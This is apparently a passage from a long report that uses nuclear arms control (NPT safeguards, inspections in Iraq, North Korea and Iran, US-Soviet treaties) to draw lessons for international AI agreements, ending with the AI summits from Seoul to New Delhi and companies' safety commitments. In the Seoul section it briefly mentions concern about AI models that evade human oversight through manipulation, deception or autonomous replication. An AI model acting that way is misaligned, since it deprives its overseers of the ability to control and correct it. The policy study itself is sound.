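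Their view of the politics is convincing, but we can learn little from the episode about whether international ownership would have worked, because no one tried it. The episode does show that a government with a monopoly on a decisive weapon can adopt an official policy of sharing control, at least on terms that suit that government. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They expect rivals to react the same way to any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

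### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Britain tested a nuclear weapon in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. By then the two superpowers could devastate each other, and neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this shared interest made the NPT possible. American and Soviet diplomats had failed to agree on controlling nuclear weapons in 1946, but they wrote much of the NPT, which mainly restricted other countries.

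The treaty divides its members into two classes. A "nuclear-weapon state" is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries to make them. All other members promise never to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material.

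In return, the non-nuclear states keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and to a share of the technology. The five nuclear states also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline and provides no inspectors to check that they do. Any member may leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. The treaty originally had a 25-year term, which the members extended indefinitely in 1995.

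India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for selling nuclear equipment.

### How safeguards work

The NPT leaves dangerous nuclear plants under national control and relies on inspectors, which is close to the arrangement that Barnard and colleagues had rejected. The IAEA makes this workable by accounting for nuclear material much as a bank accounts for money, for example at a factory that makes reactor fuel containing plutonium.

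The government first declares the factory to the IAEA and provides its design. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a national office then measures how much nuclear material the country's sites receive, produce, ship and lose, and reports the totals to the agency.

Next, inspectors check that the accounts balance. If the factory began the year with 100 kg of plutonium, received 60 kg and shipped 50 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If a physical count finds 109.5 kg, half a kilogram is unaccounted for. Small gaps are normal because scales are imperfect and powder sticks inside equipment. The inspectors therefore calculate whether measurement error could explain the difference.

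Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear sites between visits. A seal on a storage container shows whether anyone has opened it, and cameras record activity around doors, cranes and cooling ponds. If the seals are intact and the recordings show nothing unusual, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurements instead of weighing everything again.

Most inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency are routine visits to declared sites. Others check a country's first declaration, and the agency can ask for a special inspection if it thinks a government has not told it enough. Inspectors count containers, weigh a random selection, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory in Austria. In 2024 they carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

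If a government cannot explain a problem, the agency's director general reports it to the 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can declare that the country has broken its safeguards agreement and refer the case to the Security Council. The Council's permanent members are the five countries that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons, and each has the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

### Why nuclear material is easy to count

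The agency plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* reproduces the definition, which allows for material a bomb-maker would lose in processing. For uranium, the agency counts only uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share.

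| Material | Significant quantity | Approximate total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 28 kg of uranium at 90%, or 42 kg at 60% |
| Low-enriched uranium (below 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1.9 tonnes of reactor fuel at 4% |

With these figures, inspectors at the imaginary fuel factory know they must be able to notice if 8 kg of the 110 kg disappears. The material suits this approach because a bomb-maker needs kilograms of it and cannot copy it. Enriching uranium or producing plutonium also takes specialised equipment. Both materials are radioactive and leave traces that a cotton swab can pick up years later. Some designers of AI agreements hope to count computer chips in the same way.

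Accounting for nuclear material becomes less reliable at large plants. If a factory handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. At one Japanese fuel plant, about 70 kg of plutonium had built up inside the equipment by 1994. Nobody had stolen it, but the agency could be sure of this only after years of argument and a costly clean-up. Seals and cameras matter most at such sites because they can show that nothing left the building even when the accounts are imprecise.

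### Iraq and the undeclared sites

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, south of Baghdad, and found its declared material in order. But Iraq was also trying to enrich uranium in secret, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not enter. One method used huge electromagnets. The United States had developed this method during the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient, and Western experts had not expected anyone to revive it.

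After invading Kuwait in August 1990, the Iraqi government also ordered its scientists to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel and make a single bomb, hoping to finish before inspectors could react. The Gulf War interrupted the work. In 1991, inspectors with sweeping powers from the Security Council uncovered the whole programme with help from a defector.

The agency's accounting had been correct, but it covered only what Iraq had declared. The agency's Board responded by confirming its right to demand special inspections of undeclared sites, and inspectors began to swab surfaces for traces of secret work. In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which countries may add to their safeguards agreements. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* explains that the protocol gives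 inspectors more information, access to undeclared places and the authority to follow up inconsistencies. The IAEA says it can credibly rule out hidden nuclear work only in countries that have both a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol.

The protocol is voluntary, and its coverage is still incomplete. Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), a reprint of an article from the agency, reports that 137 of the 182 countries with comprehensive safeguards also had the protocol in force in 2024. For 75 of these, the agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. It could rule out secret material in only about two-fifths of the countries under comprehensive safeguards. The agency needs a long time to reach this conclusion even about a cooperative country, so the low figure is not a sign of widespread cheating.

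### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Samples from the site indicated that it had separated plutonium several times and probably had more than it admitted. In February 1993 the IAEA's Board demanded a special inspection of two places where waste from the separation might be. North Korea refused and said that it would leave the treaty.

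The safeguards had worked to the extent that inspectors had caught a false declaration through chemical analysis alone. But when the Board took the matter to the Security Council, the Council did little more than ask North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal. North Korea suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

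That deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty in January 2003, arguing that it needed to give only one more day's notice. It tested its first bomb in 2006, and years of UN sanctions have not persuaded it to disarm. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists readiness to return to North Korea "if and when requested" among the agency's aims.

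Its case shows a weakness that better inspections cannot fix. A country can use its NPT membership to obtain nuclear training and equipment, then leave when it is close to building a bomb. Other members can punish it, but by then it may already be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### Iran

Iran began secret weapons work in the late 1990s. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed hidden nuclear sites, and IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. As with the Soviet biological programme, the first public disclosure came from outside the treaty's inspection system. Enforcement then worked better than it had with North Korea. The IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions from 2006, and the pressure contributed to a deal in 2015.

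Under that deal, Iran could keep only about 200 kg of uranium enriched to at most 3.67%, which contained roughly 7 kg of uranium-235, a tenth of a significant quantity. Iran also accepted unusually close monitoring, and other countries lifted many sanctions. Critics objected that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its role in regional conflicts, and that Iran might still cheat. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Wasil and colleagues note that IAEA reports showed Iran still complying at first, but it complied less as the sanctions tightened.

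By June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a level with no convincing civilian purpose in Iran. That was more than ten "significant quantities", the IAEA's term for the approximate amount of material from which a nuclear bomb could be made. On 12 June the IAEA's Board of Governors declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and American bombers joined the attacks on 22 June.

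The attacks damaged Iran's enrichment plants and cut off inspectors' access. The IAEA aims to detect any diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month, but by the time of its report on Iran that November, it had been unable to verify the stockpile for five months (IAEA, 2025). The agency's head told the Board that inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites, but that full inspections had not resumed (IAEA, 2025). Earlier Security Council sanctions were also back in force, according to the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the Board.

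The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. Later that year, Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, judged that the two countries' efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate away its programme had not yet succeeded.

From 2016 to 2018, inspectors could verify that Iran was keeping within the tight limits of its nuclear deal. The record for those years gives more support to people who blame the American withdrawal from a working deal than to people who see Iran as proof that inspections fail. It is impossible to know whether Iran would have stayed within the limits, since several were due to expire over the following decade or so.

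### How much credit the treaty deserves

In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them: the five that the treaty recognises, along with India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads left on their territory.

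However, Kennedy's warning is a poor measure of the treaty's effect. He was describing a danger he wanted governments to prevent, and many countries that could have built a bomb may never have wanted one enough to pay for it.

The main rival explanation is that powerful allies made the bomb unnecessary or pressured countries not to pursue it. West Germany, Japan and South Korea had the technical ability to build one but relied on American protection. When South Korea tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium in the 1970s, the United States threatened the alliance, and South Korea cancelled the purchase. Taiwan worked towards a bomb despite being bound by the NPT, until the United States made it close a research reactor in 1988. The historian Francis Gavin has argued that American governments worked for decades to keep other countries from getting the bomb, using alliances, threats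 and sanctions as well as treaties.

This explains the behaviour of America's allies better than that of other countries. Sweden was neutral and had a serious weapons programme, but it abandoned the programme in the 1960s and signed the NPT in 1968. Argentina and Brazil, rivals without an American nuclear guarantee, began to inspect each other's nuclear sites in the early 1990s, before either had joined the NPT. This suggests that inspections can build confidence even where the treaty does not apply.

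In a 2016 statistical study, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that countries that had ratified the NPT were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after the two tried to account for the fact that countries with little interest in the bomb are more willing to sign. No statistical method can fully correct for this. The treaty and American alliances also supported each other. American officials could press South Korea to ratify an agreement that many other countries had accepted, and inspectors could then tell those officials whether South Korea was complying.

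The evidence suggests that the treaty helped most with countries that were undecided about the bomb or had an ally to protect them. It did much less to stop governments that felt threatened and were prepared to bear isolation, such as North Korea's. The NPT allows the leading powers to keep their weapons, so an AI agreement modelled on it would be harder to make work if it also had to restrain those powers.

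### The 2026 review conference

Non-nuclear members have long complained that the five nuclear states have not kept their side of the bargain. They raise this at review conferences, normally held every five years, where members try to agree on a final document by consensus. Members failed to agree in 2015 and 2022. They failed for the third time in a row on 22 May 2026, even though the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, according to Perry World House.

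The failure has no direct legal effect, because the treaty's obligations remain in force with or without a final document. But the nuclear states are giving the others more reason to complain. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026 with no successor, and China is expanding its arsenal. In March President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal too and adopt a policy of "forward deterrence" to strengthen the security of other European states. This protection may give those states less reason to build their own bombs, but France is providing it by adding to weapons it promised to negotiate away.

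## Nuclear weapons: limits agreed between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their nuclear programmes in 1963, with a partial ban on tests that required no inspectors. Over the next five decades they capped and then cut their missiles and warheads. At first they checked on each other only from a distance, but by the 1990s each opened up its missiles for the other's inspectors. The last of their treaties limiting these weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026.

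### Three inspections or seven

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. The main difficulty was detecting underground tests. An explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but an underground one may show up abroad only as a tremor that seismologists at the time could not always tell from an earthquake. American officials therefore wanted to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors each year.

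According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year in August 1960, when the United States was suggesting 20. Soviet leaders resumed testing a year later and then withdrew the offer, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted inspections again in December 1962, partly because of a misunderstanding. The American negotiator Arthur Dean had spoken informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history of the talks, reports that the Soviet side thought Dean would accept two to four inspections, while Dean insisted he had said eight to ten.

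Khrushchev also offered to host three automatic seismic stations. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that all three sites were outside the main earthquake zones, so the instruments would not help much in identifying earthquakes. He promised to accept any reasonable precaution against spying by inspectors on their way to a site. Khrushchev answered that inspection was unnecessary and that he was offering two or three visits only to reach an agreement.

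By April 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to seven inspections, and the Soviet Union was still offering three. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that this gap "should not be impossible to resolve". Their letter, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), suggested a quota covering several years instead of one. Khrushchev wanted to agree on the number of inspections before working out the details, while the Western leaders wanted to know how inspectors would work before they agreed on a number.

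Daley points out that three and seven were both political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither number came from a seismologist. Better instruments might have narrowed the gap, but they would not have persuaded Khrushchev that inspectors were not spies.

In July, Khrushchev told the Western envoys in Moscow that he would allow no inspections. The negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could monitor from outside the other's territory. They finished in 12 days, and the US Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty by 80 votes to 19. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop weapons development. In August the American government began preparing a series of more powerful underground tests.

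Better technology has since solved much of the seismological problem. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes a network of about 300 sensor stations that supports the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. The network detected all six of North Korea's known tests. But the treaty has never entered into force, because several of the countries that must ratify it have not.

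### The Cuban missile crisis and the hotline

The talks of 1963 followed the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and the two countries were close to war for 13 days. At the end of the crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev wrote to each other about renewing work on arms control. In December, Khrushchev argued that stopping nuclear tests was a "far simpler question" than the one they had just settled.

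The Cuban missile crisis frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev into wanting an agreement, but Khrushchev still did not trust inspectors. They succeeded in the summer of 1963 because they chose a useful ban that could be verified without inspectors, on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater.

The crisis also showed how badly the two governments communicated. Messages took hours to encode, transmit and translate, and Khrushchev had some of his read out on Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline". In 1987 they added two round-the-clock offices, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which later exchanged the routine notices that arms treaties required. With these links, either government could explain an alarming missile movement before the other drew the wrong conclusion.

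### SALT I and counting by satellite

American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in 1960, and Soviet satellites were soon photographing the United States. Each government could now count the other's missile silos without its permission. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in 1969, and in May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow.

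The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and at sea for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against such missiles to two sites in each country, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The two countries later reduced this to one site each. The limits on defences left both countries open to retaliation. This removed one reason to build more missiles, since a country that expected its rival to shoot down most of its missiles would have built more of them to get through.

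The Soviet Union refused inspections for fear of espionage, according to Baker. The two sides relied instead on "national technical means", meaning satellites, radar and other equipment for watching another country from a distance. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* notes that each promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or deliberately hide weapons. A joint commission met to discuss any doubts.

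This arrangement affected what the negotiators could limit. A satellite can photograph a silo or a submarine under construction, but its pictures don't show how many warheads are inside a missile. The Interim Agreement therefore limited launchers but not warheads. Both countries fitted their missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets, so their arsenals kept growing during the freeze.

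Satellites could detect large construction projects much more easily than small mobile missiles. In 1983 the United States spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials claimed that it was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 they admitted that it broke the treaty, and they later dismantled it. The radar took years to build, which gave the Americans time to object before it was working.

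### The INF Treaty and inspectors at factory gates

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles travelled on trucks, so satellites alone could not show that none remained. Mikhail Gorbachev, Soviet leader from 1985, was more willing than his predecessors to let foreign inspectors in. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, records that by July 1987 the Soviet government had agreed in principle to data exchanges, inspections of missile bases and observation of the missiles' destruction.

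American negotiators had demanded short-notice inspections of any suspicious site, but the United States grew more cautious once the Soviet Union began to agree. It dropped the demand in August 1987. Intelligence agencies and defence companies did not want Soviet inspectors making the same demand in America.

The most unusual inspections took place at Votkinsk, a Russian town where a factory had assembled the banned SS-20 missile. The factory was still allowed to make a larger long-range missile, part of which looked very similar to the SS-20 from the outside. About 30 American inspectors lived by the gate to make sure no SS-20s came out, and a Soviet team kept a similar watch at a plant in Magna, Utah.

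The inspectors watched the factory's fence but could not go inside. Any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile had to leave through a gate they controlled, where they measured the vehicle's load and, if necessary, X-rayed it. In March 1990 the factory sent out some missiles without letting the Americans use their new X-ray scanner, because Soviet officials feared that it would reveal too much about the permitted missile. The two sides changed the equipment and procedures to address this, and the scanner was working by the end of the month. American critics had cited the delay as proof that "peace was not verifiable", according to The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*.

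The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists reports that in the treaty's first decade, American inspectors made 452 inspections and escorted 270 foreign teams around American sites.

### START I

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in July 1991, extended inspections to long-range missiles and bombers. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, although it counted warheads by a formula that did not always match the number carried.

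Several of its rules made weapons easier to check. Different types of missile had to look different, mobile missiles had to stay within certain areas, and each country had to open the roofs of some missile shelters so that the other's satellites could see inside. The two sides also exchanged data from missile test flights.

However, the treaty allowed either country to suspend almost all of this inspection and reporting in a crisis. Mobile missiles survive an attack by scattering, and reporting their locations would give the rival country a list of targets. Inspections could therefore have stopped when both governments most wanted reassurance.

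The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty followed in 2002. It set lower limits, but they applied for only one day, and the treaty had no inspections of its own. American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently verify Russian compliance after START I expired, but they expected Russia to comply because large arsenals were expensive. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis, quoted by Baker, called the agreement "domestic political theater".

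### New START

New START, signed in 2010 and in force from February 2011, restored detailed verification. Each country could have no more than:

- 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers in total, including those not deployed

"Deployed" roughly meant ready for use. Each deployed bomber counted as one warhead, no matter how many it could carry, so the true totals could be somewhat higher.

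Every six months the two governments exchanged lists of their weapons and where they kept them. They also notified each other when, for example, a missile left a base for repairs, and by 2023 they had exchanged more than 25,000 of these notices. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites, such as storage depots.

At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads were on each missile. The inspectors then chose a missile, and the hosts opened its nose. A soft cover hid the design of the warheads but let the inspectors count them.

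A few visits could check a large arsenal because the hosts did not know in advance which missile the inspectors would choose. If a country understated the number of warheads on a fifth of its missiles, inspectors would have a 20% chance of discovering this by checking one missile at random, and about an 89% chance by checking ten. If it lied about only one missile in fifty, inspectors checking ten would discover it about 18% of the time, but a few extra warheads would hardly matter to a rival with 1,550 of its own.

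### How long verification took and what it cost

| Agreement | In force | Main limit | How the parties checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Since 1963 | Nuclear tests only underground | Sensors outside the other's territory |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972–1977 | A freeze on long-range missile launchers | Satellites and radar |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles of 500 to 5,500 km range | The same, with data exchanges and, until 2001, inspections |
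| START I | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | The same, with inspections throughout |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers | The same, but inspections stopped in 2020 |

The superpowers took 15 years to get from satellite monitoring to regular inspections, and another four to agree on inspections of their long-range missiles. Baker, who did the research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA, for example, at first inspected only research reactors. Baker argues that a limited system makes a stronger one easier to accept, because governments learn that they can tolerate inspectors. He recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI as well, provided that governments can expand it quickly.

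The history partly supports this. The INF inspections made the START inspections less alarming. But years of satellite monitoring had not made Soviet leaders any more willing to admit inspectors, and they agreed to do so only after Gorbachev took power. A modest system may therefore prepare governments for a political opening, but it does not create one.

The direct costs of verification were small by military standards. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022, and the organisation that monitors nuclear tests had about $100 million for verification in 2020. Under the INF Treaty and the two START treaties, each side could make between 10 and 28 regular inspections a year. The American armed forces complained before the New START talks that these inspections disrupted work at military bases. The negotiators replaced START I's many types of inspection with two and stopped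 stationing inspectors at factory gates, which had been expensive and not very useful. They kept some sharing of test-flight data because several senators insisted on it, although the chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, thought it was no longer needed.

Baker found only one accusation of a serious secret violation under the INF Treaty, START I or New START. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. INF inspections had ended in 2001, so American agencies had to rely on satellites and other intelligence. Baker tentatively judges that this monitoring was good enough.

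That is an impressive record, but neither country is widely thought to have tried to build a large hidden force of extra long-range missiles, which would be the worst violation. The checks may have deterred them. Or neither government may have thought extra missiles were worth the expense, in which case the system has never faced a hard test.

### Whether such treaties need equals

Many people conclude from this history that rivals limit their weapons only when they are roughly equal. The failure of the Baruch Plan, when only the United States had the bomb, supports this view. So does Senator J. William Fulbright's argument for the 1963 test ban, made in a speech preserved in the CIA's files. He thought the Soviet Union would comply partly because its recent tests had convinced its scientists that they had reached "a rough technical parity" with the Americans, though he admitted this was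 speculation.

The numbers do not fit a strict version of the claim. In 1963 the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. The 1972 freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based long-range missiles and the United States with 1,054, although the United States was ahead in bombers and in fitting several warheads to one missile. Under the INF Treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. By the time of New START, Russia's economy was a small fraction of America's.

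From the late 1960s, each country could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Neither could then expect to win a war by adding more missiles, so they gave up little by accepting limits. The ABM Treaty helped preserve this balance. The 1963 treaty came before the balance was secure, but it was also less restrictive, since both countries could go on developing weapons through underground tests.

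Equal numbers still mattered in domestic politics. Many American senators disliked that the 1972 agreement allowed the Soviet Union more missiles, and Congress asked that future treaties not give the United States lower limits than the Soviet Union. The later treaties set the same ceilings for both. China has consistently refused to join talks on reducing nuclear weapons, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A common ceiling would barely restrict China unless it was very low, while a freeze at present numbers would keep China's arsenal smaller than the other two.

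The evidence therefore suggests that each side must believe it cannot gain a decisive advantage by racing, and that its leaders must be able to defend the terms at home, but that the two sides need not be equal. This evidence comes from a few treaties between the same two countries, which is a small basis for a general rule.

### How the limits ended

The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002 to build defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea. Russia responded by abandoning START II, which had never taken effect. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to American missile defences, the kind of competition that the ABM Treaty was meant to prevent.

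The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in August 2019 for a different reason. It had spent years trying to get Russia to give up the missile Russia had tested, but Russia denied that the missile broke the treaty. American officials also complained that China, which was not a party, could build as many such missiles as it liked. Verification had worked in this case, but detecting the violation gave the United States no way to make Russia stop.

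New START lasted longer. In 2021 the two countries extended it for five years, but they never resumed the inspections they had paused in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and that August blocked an American attempt to restart them. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but said that Russia would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The United States then stopped sharing its own data.

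In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded "like a good idea to me" (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*), but the United States had not replied when the treaty expired (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The day after it expired, DiNanno, the American arms control official, told a conference in Geneva that a treaty "with only one nuclear power is simply inappropriate in 2026", RFE/RL reported. The American government wanted a new agreement that included China.

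Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this useful but far from enough, because the three countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. It urges all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START.

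## Summits and talks after Bletchley, 2024 to 2026

Governments have held three more AI summits since Bletchley, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Their declarations are not binding, and safety took up much less of the agenda in Paris and New Delhi than at first. The testing institutes and the scientific report that began in 2023 have continued, though the United States gave its institute a new mission and did not back the report's second edition. In 2026 the American and Chinese presidents began discussing AI directly, and in September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. In November an American official reported a further understanding on military AI, but neither government has published it.

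### Seoul, May 2024

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Safety was already only one of its three themes, alongside innovation and inclusivity.

The leaders of the ten countries and the EU that had agreed on testing at Bletchley met by video on the first day. They adopted the Seoul Declaration and an annex on scientific cooperation. In the annex, reproduced in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders expressed a "shared ambition" to build an international network for the science of AI safety. They said they might share information about models, monitor safety incidents and make their testing methods compatible.

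Ministers from a larger group met on the second day. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists 27 countries and the EU. The ministers were more specific about dangerous AI than governments had been at Bletchley. They agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it helped someone acquire chemical or biological weapons. They were also concerned about models that could evade human oversight, for example through "manipulation and deception or autonomous replication and adaptation", according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024).

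The ministers then agreed to try to develop shared thresholds before the next summit, for levels of risk that would be unacceptable unless a model had adequate safeguards. The Bletchley Declaration had nothing like this, and a treaty that limited dangerous models would need such thresholds.

China took part in the ministers' discussions in person, but the law firm Freshfields noted that China was not among the 27 countries that agreed to the statement. China had signed the more general Bletchley Declaration in 2023.

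### Paris, February 2025

France held the next summit, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The French government chose five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety was part of the trust theme. More than 1,000 people attended, and President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI.

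About 60 signatories, including China, India and the European Union, endorsed the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. They wanted AI to be accessible, open, ethical and safe, and to avoid a market dominated by a few companies. They briefly praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted companies' voluntary commitments, but did not set any of the risk thresholds that the ministers in Seoul had planned to work out by then.

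The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he was there to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. A declaration with more on dangerous capabilities might have persuaded Britain to sign, but it would hardly have persuaded the Trump administration, which had taken office three weeks earlier.

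### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit opened on 16 February 2026. It was the first in the series held in a developing country, and its exhibition drew hundreds of thousands of visitors. "Safe and trusted AI" was one of seven themes, which also included skills, science, economic growth and wider access to computing power and data.

Around 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, about three times as many as had signed at Bletchley. This time the United States and Britain endorsed it along with China. Its initiatives, such as a shared collection of tools for testing whether AI systems are trustworthy, are all voluntary. Leading AI companies separately promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their products and to test models in more languages. These promises are useful, but they would not stop a company from releasing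 a dangerous model.

The United States signed the Delhi text after refusing to sign the Paris one, but the leader of its delegation, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." This suggests that the United States objects to shared rules and institutions more than to joint declarations.

Many of the countries that joined in Paris and New Delhi worry more about being left without AI than about losing control of it. Their presence partly answered critics who thought Bletchley had ignored jobs and discrimination. However, no later summit continued the work on thresholds. The gaps between summits have grown from six months to nine and then twelve. Switzerland has said it will host the next one, in Geneva in 2027.

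### Whether the companies kept their word

At Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with Zhipu AI of China, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit. The framework would explain how the company measured severe risks, which levels of risk it considered intolerable and what it would do to stay below them. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reported the strongest promise, which was not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not reduce its risks enough.

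Most of the leading developers published a framework, though some were late. xAI had only a draft by the Paris summit and finished it that August. The second International AI Safety Report counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, compared with 20 that had signed the commitments.

It is harder to judge whether companies have followed their frameworks. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, without the usual safety report, which it published some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

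The commitments let each company choose its own thresholds, so a company can relax them without formally breaking its word, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause. The promise to halt a dangerous model was the closest any of the summits came to limiting AI development, and it depended on the judgement of competing companies.

Some governments have since turned part of the Seoul promise into law. The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and in September California passed a law requiring large developers to publish a safety framework. These laws apply only to companies doing business there, and neither is part of an agreement between countries.

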